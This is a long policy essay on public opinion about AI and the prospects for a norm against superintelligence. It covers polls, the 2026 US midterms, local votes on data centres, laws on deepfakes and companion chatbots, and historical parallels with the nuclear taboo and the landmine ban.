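The polls have value even though respondents know little about AI. Voters rarely understand the technical details of nuclear power or food safety, but they still have reasonable views about how much risk to accept and whom to trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, an opinion people can hold without knowing how models are trained.

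### Which fears come first

Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. Human misuse was the answer for 52% and AI agents for 33%. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

Campaigners against superintelligence mainly warn about loss of human control, which was the second most common fear. But respondents had to choose one fear, and many people hold both. Those who chose the most common fear may also support a limit on AI's power, because a more capable AI could help people do more harm. AP-NORC did not make respondents choose, and about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. About as many wanted the government to protect workers.

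Voters also worry about everyday harms. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped. For American jobs the split was 56% to 21%, and for the national economy it was 42% to 27%.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic AI risks made people more concerned about those risks, but not less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater worry. Their experiments, published in 2025, involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They tested the argument, made by some critics of the campaign against superintelligence, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

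These fears are different from revulsion. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", words people also use to describe risky investments. Anger is less common but growing. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 30% felt angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024. It also found that 48% of daily AI users were worried about AI, almost the same share as in the whole population.

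### China, India and the rest of the world

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more excited or more concerned. About half of Americans, Italians and Australians were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. Unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap with India, where many people had heard little about AI, but it doesn't explain the gap with South Korea, where AI is widespread.

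Pew did not include China in that survey, but a 2024 poll by Ipsos did, and 83% of its Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. In a late 2025 poll by the public relations firm Edelman, which has technology companies among its clients, 54% of Chinese respondents welcomed the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while 17% of Americans welcomed it and 49% rejected it.

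These figures call for some caution because Ipsos recruits online and its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than China's population as a whole. Chinese people may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But a gap of more than forty points is too large to dismiss as a sampling flaw.

People who are enthusiastic about AI products can also support strict rules. In a Pew survey, 89% of Indians said they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Indians may therefore worry less partly because they expect their government to deal with the problems. But Pew asked about regulation in general, so we can't tell from this result how many Indians would support a ban on superintelligence.

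Countries could agree to ban AI even if some of their populations fear it less than others. China's government could agree to a ban without much public pressure if it thought the alternative was more dangerous. But a norm shared by many countries would be harder to build while public opinion differs this much.

### The trend since 2023

Concern about AI in the United States rose suddenly after ChatGPT appeared. Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2022, and 52% were in 2023. The figure stayed close to half through 2025, though AI improved enormously and many more people started using it.

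Some other measures even improved for a while. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026. In Fox News's open-ended question about AI, the share of voters who called it dangerous or said they were afraid fell from 16% in 2023 to 10%, while the share who expressed caution or distrust rose from 8% to 12% (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). So fear does not automatically increase as AI becomes more powerful, and people can get used to it.

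Opinion of AI has worsened more recently. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2025). By September 2026 the figure was 53%, almost unchanged since March. The health research lobby group Research!America asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about risks such as job loss. *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026) shows the first statement ahead by 52% to 33% in 2020, but the second ahead by 49% to 43% in 2026.

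Most voters seem to have wanted slower AI development even before this recent change. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that wants more regulation, lists a YouGov poll from August 2023, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of voters preferred slower development. It also lists an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needed to slow down. The two polls used different questions and samples, so they can't establish that support fell.

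## Has public worry changed votes, laws or behaviour?

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without acting on that view. Politicians care more about an issue's salience, which is how much it affects the way people vote, spend or act. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 needed. A common explanation is that the few people who opposed the checks were more willing to base their vote on the issue.

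Political scientists have found that opinion influences policy, but unreliably. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. Martin Gilens and Page later studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that even when about 80% of Americans wanted a change, they got it only 43% of the time. Paul Burstein concluded in a 2003 review that policy follows opinion more closely on issues the public considers important. Pepper Culpepper argued in 2011 that business lobbies win most easily on issues that voters ignore.

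### How much AI mattered to voters

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026. The table combines polls reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). Data centres are warehouses of computers that train and run AI.

| Poll | What voters had to say about the issue | AI or data centres | For comparison |
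|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8 to 12 October | Among the most important | AI: 35% | Economy 85%, Iran war 64% |
| Gallup, 1 to 19 October | Extremely important | Building data centres: 30% | Iran 47% |
| NBC News, October | The single most important | AI data centres: 3% | Cost of living came first |
| TrueDot, 29 October | The single most important | Data centres: 3% | 14th of 15 issues |
| AP Voter Poll, election | Crucial | AI data centres: about 25% | Corruption and cost of living well ahead |
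| NBC News exit poll | A crucial or major factor | AI and data centres: 56% | Corruption 90%, cost of living 89% |

An experiment by TrueDot helps explain how the same issue could score both 3% and 56%. The firm asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked a follow-up question only if they said yes. Of that entire half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably like the issue to look small, but its interests can't easily explain the gap because TrueDot split the sample at random.

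A third is probably nearer the truth than 56%, though even that is a lot for an issue that hardly anyone mentioned in 2024. But most of these questions were about data centres, which people dislike for many reasons. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harm from AI. None of the polls in the table measured how many people based their vote on superintelligence.

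Neither party has won voters' trust on AI. Labow reported that in September's AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Worried voters who trust neither party have little reason to switch between them, but a party that won people's trust could gain a lot.

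### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president backs, wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

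Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped to write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the industry didn't get a friendlier candidate, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

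In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

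Larger press figures for election spending include money from the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning. But about $170 million of the $250 million was crypto money, according to her later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). That includes the $64 million that crypto groups spent trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate.

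Brown won in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger at data centres with helping Democrats win control of Congress. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicised the result, wants the issue to matter.

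Data centres probably did not decide many races. Trump was unpopular and prices were high, so Republicans would probably have done badly anyway. Reason noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. That may be because Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, or because Democrats in harder races were more likely to try the message. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

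### Sexual deepfakes and chatbots for children

Laws have advanced furthest against sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of a person, usually a woman, naked or having sex. They began to spread online in 2017, and Virginia outlawed sharing them in 2019. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Most US states have their own laws, and England and Wales also criminalise making the images.

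The publication *Indicator* studied 85 websites that use AI to undress people in photographs and estimated in 2025 that they had about 18.5 million visitors a month. But hardly anyone publicly defends the demand for these images, and no large company depends on it. The images also harm identifiable people. Most states had already outlawed sharing real intimate photographs without consent, so lawmakers only had to extend a rule that voters already accepted.

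Rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, have not gone as far. Several parents sued AI companies after their children killed themselves, and in October 2025 California passed a law regulating these chatbots. Operators must prevent the chatbots from producing sexual images for users they know to be minors, remind those users at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and have a plan for responding to anyone who mentions suicide. The same month, senators from both parties proposed a national ban on AI companions for minors.

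California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the makers could rule out certain harms. He feared that it could end up banning minors from using them altogether. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. So where many people used the product, legislators mostly made it safer instead of banning it. The teenagers' lack of a vote does not explain the difference from Australia, where legislators went further with a social media law covering children who also could not vote.

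### Data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown much faster. In January 2026, 37% of people polled by Politico said they would support a data centre within three miles of their home and 28% said they would oppose one. By July, support had fallen to 24% and opposition had risen to 41%, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026). In Independence, Missouri, five councillors voted for a data centre. Two of them lost their next primaries, and voters removed another in a special election.

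Lundry, who built a tracker of local ballot measures, counted 47 on data centres in ten states in November. Voters chose the more restrictive side in 46 of them, usually by a wide margin. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, overturned four rezonings by about 80%, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 measures and also found only one exception, while Reason found two. The trackers disagree about which measures to include, but they all show the more restrictive side winning almost every vote.

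The restrictive side did better when a measure directly concerned data centres. Advisory votes on whether people wanted data centres went 81% against them on average. Measures that only changed a planning procedure, without mentioning data centres, averaged 51% for the restrictive side. A Stockton University poll also found more opposition to data centres closer to home. New Jersey voters were evenly split on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

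This is mostly opposition to having a data centre nearby. A town that bans data centres avoids the noise and the demand for water, but the developer can build elsewhere and train the same model. Ten of the 47 votes were also only advisory. Still, enough local refusals could slow the whole industry. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security firm, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects in three months of 2025, though the delayed projects may still go ahead.

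Concern has also spread beyond towns with data centre projects. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. State governments may now act, though so far there are only promises. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions, and that senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a state tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion.

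### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

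The summary defines superintelligence more broadly than most people would. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The best chatbots already match people at many tasks, so a court might decide that the ban covers them. That would weaken the argument that banning superintelligence takes away nothing consumers now have. Another part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what campaigners fear.

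*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But it faced long odds in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. It has not become law and will lapse in early January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. The new Democratic majorities should improve its chances of a hearing, but Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as a proposal from leading progressives, who would still have to persuade moderates in their own party. Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

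| Target | Furthest stage reached in the United States | What the restriction does |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Federal crime, plus laws in most states | Bans publishing the images |
| Companion chatbots for minors | State safety laws | Mostly limits content, not access |
| Data centres | Binding local bans and moratoriums | Stops building in one place |
| Superintelligence | A bill in Congress | Would stop development nationwide |

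States have passed some laws on advanced AI in general. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they allow development to continue.

### Boycotts, cancellations and refusal at work

Consumers who dislike AI companies can boycott them without waiting for a law. The best-known boycott, QuitGPT, began in early 2026 over political donations by OpenAI's president and grew at the end of February when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Organisers claimed more than a million supporters, including people who had only signed a pledge.

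Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which topped Apple's download chart. They were rejecting one company's conduct and kept using AI. ChatGPT still grew, reaching about 1.2 billion weekly users in December by OpenAI's count.

The language-learning company Duolingo has reported one of the few measurable business effects of public opposition to AI. In April 2025 its chief executive announced that it would become "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users protested on social media. Daily users still grew by 40% over the year to that summer, but this was at the bottom of the company's forecast, and the chief executive partly blamed the reaction to his announcement.

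Workers have had more success when they refused together. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now prevents studios from making them use AI or counting its output as a writer's work. The contract does not ban AI, and writers may use it if the studio agrees. Quiet refusal is harder to measure. In a 2025 survey for Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, 31% of employees admitted undermining their employer's AI plans, for example by refusing to use the tools. The company sells help with this problem, so the figure may be too high.

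Despite public worry, the share of American employees who used AI in their job at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 45% in late 2025, according to Gallup. People who moralize AI used it much less in the grading experiment by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, but there are too few of them to reverse the trend.

### Does revulsion explain the pattern?

A sceptic can say this record confirms the original argument. Legislators acted almost unanimously against sexual deepfakes, which appal people, and imposed some limits on chatbots that talk to children about sex or suicide. But they have not stopped the development of more powerful AI, which worries people without disgusting them. On this view, polls about superintelligence will have little effect until people feel something stronger than caution.

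Data centres fit this explanation poorly. People object to them mostly because of electricity bills, and a warehouse full of computers is not disgusting. Yet voters have restricted them in dozens of places within a year. Ordinary voters would lose little from restrictions on either deepfakes or data centres. The harm from each is also easy to picture, and a law can address it locally or by punishing individuals.

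Supporters of a ban also blame powerful interests for the slow progress of general limits on AI. Industry-funded super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). No comparable lobby defends deepfake pornography. Outlawing it also gives China no advantage, whereas opponents of a halt to AI development can warn that China would continue.

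A dispute over state laws offers some support for both explanations. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan, popular with AI companies, that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years. Some senators objected that it would weaken protections for children. That December, Trump ordered his officials to draft a law overriding state rules on AI, except those on child safety and most of those on data centres. The industry and the White House gave way on the issues where voters were angriest, but kept fighting over general regulation.

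The lobbying explanation may be wrong. AI money did poorly in the November elections, so if industry pressure is the main obstacle, Congress should become bolder. If it does not, low salience or fear of China would be a better explanation. It is too early to tell, because the bill to ban superintelligence is only ten weeks old, and Congress took eight years to make publishing sexual deepfakes a federal crime even though almost nobody defended them.

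## Could worry about AI grow into a lasting norm?

Norms often take decades to form, so worry about AI could still become one despite slow progress in Congress. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and it took until 1930 for twenty countries to give women the vote. Nearly fifty more did so over the next twenty years.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink drew on this history in 1998 to explain how international norms develop. A norm begins when advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that an accepted practice is wrong. One was Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859, then helped to found what became the Red Cross and to bring about the first Geneva Convention. Advocates do better when they connect the new norm to something people already believe. Opponents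 of female circumcision made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

Once about a third of states accept a norm, it can reach a tipping point. Other governments then adopt it quickly, even without pressure at home, because they want their peers' approval. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

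Many norms never reach a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink had no theory of why tipping points occur when they do, and the one-third figure mostly describes norms that succeeded, so it is a poor basis for forecasts. But their stages help show where AI stands.

| Stage | What it would look like for superintelligence | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates promote the norm | Scientists, campaigners and politicians persuade governments that building it is wrong | Well under way, with campaign groups and bills in two countries |
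| A threshold of states adopts it | About 64 of the UN's 193 members prohibit it, including the most important ones | No country appears to have done so |
| People take it for granted | Companies would no more propose it than propose cloning a child | Leading companies say openly that they are trying to build it |

For superintelligence, the critical states are the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, and perhaps Taiwan and the Netherlands, because of their role in making advanced chips.

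Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that a norm can exist before everyone obeys it. One sign is that people who break it feel they have to explain themselves. The heads of AI companies often do this, arguing that if they held back, a less careful rival would reach the same goal first. But they announce that goal openly, whereas Iraq, as Price noted, would not admit to using gas.

### Nuclear weapons after Hiroshima

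Nuclear weapons are a hard test of whether a norm can develop without early revulsion, because most Americans welcomed their first use and governments have always valued them. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) compares what Americans said about the bombing of Japan in 1945 with what they said seventy years later.

| What the United States should have done | November 1945 | 2015 |
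|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb on an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

Support for bombing the cities fell from 76% to 31%. But more people chose none of these answers in 2015, and it is easier to regret using a weapon in an old war than to refuse to use one in a new war.

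The political scientist Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case that a taboo has restrained American leaders from using nuclear weapons, most fully in a 2007 book. No country has used them in war since 1945, and the usual explanation is deterrence, or fear of retaliation. Tannenwald argued that this cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, when its battlefield opponents had none. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. Tannenwald treats such complaints as evidence that the taboo already constrained leaders who did not share it.

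She gives much of the credit for the taboo to protest movements and to countries without nuclear weapons, which pressed the issue at the United Nations. Nuclear tests also frightened people. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died within months.

Leaders had practical reasons for restraint too. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that small nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam and might encourage others to use them against American troops. Before the 1991 Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study the nuclear option, and they found that seriously damaging a single Iraqi armoured division would take many weapons. Leaders also had to think about opinion abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes a secret American strategy paper from 1950, which predicted that Americans would probably support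 a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt it was just.

Even if Tannenwald is right, the taboo covers using nuclear weapons, not owning them. A norm against superintelligence would have to stop people from building it, because its makers might be unable to control it afterwards. It would therefore be more like the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons, which almost every country has accepted but which did not stop India, Pakistan or North Korea from building them.

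Decades without nuclear war also gave the norm authority, because any leader who used nuclear weapons would have been the first since Truman to do so. A decade without superintelligence would not create the same kind of tradition if companies spent that decade trying to build it.

### Would Americans use the bomb today?

*Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on why countries have not used nuclear weapons, contrasts explanations based on fear of retaliation with those based on moral restraint. In recent work, researchers have mostly tested these explanations with survey experiments and war games.

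In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and that the United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons, and they varied the odds of success between respondents. When both weapons were equally likely to work, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons was weak and had few of the features of a taboo. Most people who opposed the nuclear strike seemed to worry that it would set a precedent for other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

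A later experiment resembled Truman's choice in 1945 more closely. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) described a hypothetical war that Iran had started. The United States could invade, at a cost of about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to end the war by bombing an Iranian city. In this 2015 survey, 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, according to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*. Among respondents who instead read about an equally deadly conventional strike, 67% preferred it to the invasion. The eleven-point gap roughly measures aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, and it is small compared with the share willing to kill civilians by either method.

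Fewer than half of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill two million people. But 60% would have approved if the president had ordered one, according to Stanford News (2017), because many people would back a president's decision even if they would have chosen differently.

Sagan and Valentino also offered some respondents a peace deal that would let Iran's supreme leader stay as a spiritual figure without political power. Support for the nuclear strike fell to 40%, about the same as support for the deal. An acceptable alternative therefore reduced support for the strike more than the aversion to nuclear weapons did.

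*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) repeated the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024, varying how many American soldiers would die if the ground war went on. Support for a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the scenario gave no figure for American deaths to 50% when it gave 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. Overall, participants chose to continue the ground war about 70% of the time.

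These results show less support for strikes than those from 2015. Even with twice as many soldiers at risk, support for the smaller strike was below 56%. But the later participants were paid online volunteers, split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so the comparison does not prove that the taboo has grown stronger.

Some participants had first seen only the strike that would kill two million people. When the researchers added the option of a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. One participant called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". A norm against superintelligence could weaken in the same way if a company presented its project as the safer alternative to a reckless rival's.

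Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In a real crisis, people would hear from allies, churches and opposition politicians before making up their minds. There is also evidence that people care about the type of weapon, since Americans favour conventional strikes over chemical and biological weapons, and put nuclear weapons last, when researchers vary only the weapon. But Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37% to 54% supported even a foreign country's use of nuclear weapons against targets that had none.

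Tannenwald's argument is mainly about leaders, so the experiments do not refute it. They show that much of the public would set the norm aside under pressure, yet the norm has held for more than eighty years. Supporters of an AI ban can take some comfort from this, since a norm may last even if the public does not find the forbidden act unthinkable. But it needs restraint from those able to break it, and for superintelligence these are the companies and governments that expect to gain most.

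### How campaigners stigmatized landmines

Armies had long treated anti-personnel landmines as cheap, ordinary weapons when six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They set out to make mines shameful by publicising photographs of children who had lost legs and stressing that mines keep killing civilians long after a war ends. In January 1997 Princess Diana walked through a minefield in Angola. By May about 60 countries supported a ban, close to Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one-third of states, and more than 120 signed a treaty in December.

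The campaign against landmines is good evidence that advocates can create a stigma within a few years, even around a weapon that armies want. But the victims were visible, and anyone could understand how a mine had hurt them. According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. A superintelligence might kill far more people, but explaining how takes a long argument.

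The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It could still protect people in the countries that joined, but a ban on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China. The landmine norm has also weakened. In 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had kept its mines.

### Miller's predicted backlash

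Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, predicted in May 2023 that people could come to see AI research as evil, and that this would slow the research more effectively than regulation. He thought job losses among educated professionals, sexual uses of AI, and violence such as assassinations by drone would help provoke the backlash. In his view, decades of films about murderous machines had already prepared the public for it.

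Miller expected the stigma to spread by contagion. AI researchers would lose friends, partners and landlords, and most would move to respectable work such as cybersecurity. Investors would avoid any large company that owned an AI laboratory, and suppliers of chips, banking and even catering would stop dealing with it. Laws would follow, and ordinary people would help enforce them by reporting secret projects. If they did, a lasting ban would not need the global police state that Barnett feared.

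Some of what Miller forecast has begun. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports protests in India, Britain and France, and students booing mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies. But investors are still putting enormous sums into data centres. Miller's forecast runs to 2043, so it is too early to call him wrong.

Miller's own comparisons suggest that stigma is weaker than he thinks. He notes that many investors avoid weapons, alcohol, tobacco, pornography and gambling, yet all five are still large industries. He also names behaviour genetics and intelligence research as stigmatized fields, and both survive, partly because the people who stayed are used to hostility. Miller argues that AI researchers are used to prestige and would give up sooner. AI companies may also be more vulnerable to stigma than tobacco companies, because they need a great deal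 of outside money to build ever larger models, while tobacco companies can fund themselves from sales.

Stigma could also make AI more dangerous if the most conscientious researchers left first. One of Miller's readers suggested that many talented people who worry about extinction were already staying out of the field for moral reasons.

Another reader pointed out that, by Miller's reasoning, sexual content should have led people to ban the internet and video games. People may have been outraged by particular uses without wanting to stop the technology. The laws on sexual deepfakes fit this objection, since legislators banned publishing the images but not general AI research.

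### A prohibition that spares chatbots

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a much narrower norm, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

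The prohibition would not cover today's chatbots, so supporters could keep using them without hypocrisy. Unlike a taboo, it would end if the two conditions were met.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the statement later that year against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A transcript appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

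Ball's main objection was that nobody could define superintelligence well enough for a law. He imagined an AI that solved the open problems in mathematics, sped up science and outperformed every lawyer and programmer. He expected something like it by about 2030 and thought a ban might forbid it, even though he did not expect it to pose the dangers that worried Tegmark. The later Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lends his objection some support, because its definition might cover existing chatbots.

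He also argued that researchers cannot establish whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least parts of it. Under a ban, only an approved group could do that work, which would give that group a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology. He doubted that countries would agree to this.

Tegmark replied that a law need not define superintelligence. It could require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system would not help terrorists make biological weapons or escape human control, much as drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe. He gave the example of thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. Regulators responded, he said, by making companies test for all kinds of harm, rather than by banning drugs that cause missing limbs. His figure of more than 100,000 American babies harmed by thalidomide is far too high.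 The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American because the US regulator had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own figure does.

Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system instead of a ban. He feared that professions threatened by AI would use licensing to block useful products, for example by demanding proof that a model would not eliminate jobs. He preferred to let companies release technology, let courts punish harm, and write standards from experience. Tegmark answered that this had worked for cars, but that nobody would allow supermarkets to sell hydrogen bombs and then learn from the mistakes. Ball agreed that lawsuits are a poor remedy for extreme disasters, since no company could pay for a pandemic. They disagreed largely about how likely such a disaster is. Ball put the chance of doom at 0.01%,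 though he later said he had made up the number on the spot.

Tegmark's version would be easier to establish, because people already accept safety tests for medicines and aircraft, and polls show more support for safety standards than for a ban. But it would also be easier to erode, because regulators who weigh benefits against risks can be persuaded to approve a system, and a company that spends billions on one will try hard to persuade them.

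### The case against moralizing AI

A moral campaign could make people less willing to listen to evidence. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the prohibition would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, but people who had learned to see it as evil might not care what scientists thought. Evidence did sway Ball. He opposed a California safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower one the next year, partly because he had seen from OpenAI's o1 model that AI could reason well enough to make biological and cyber attacks a more serious risk. Calling people like him evil would probably not have changed their minds.

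Moral campaigns can also polarize. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues found in 2005 that people with strong moral convictions about an issue wanted more distance from those who disagreed. If opposing AI became part of one party's identity, the other might defend AI for that reason alone. This has not happened in the United States so far. Most people in both parties think AI is moving too fast, and only a minority see it as a moral issue.

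However, refusing to weigh harms against benefits can make a limit easier to keep. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" was an easier limit for enemies to observe than "some gas", because everyone could recognise it without negotiation. Once a country starts asking whether a small breach might be worthwhile, its rivals will ask too. AI improves gradually, so no line between permitted and forbidden models is as obvious. Campaigners would have to agree on one, such as a limit on computing power, and then persuade people to treat it as special.

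Luccioni and LaCroix make a different objection, that people who oppose "AI" are often unclear about what they oppose. The word covers methods, products, companies and imaginary future machines. Protesters' posters have shown killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use. Vandals wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on the walls of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating AI as one powerful, independent agent helps companies market it, because a product that could destroy the world sounds valuable. They think it also distracts from the harm particular systems do now.

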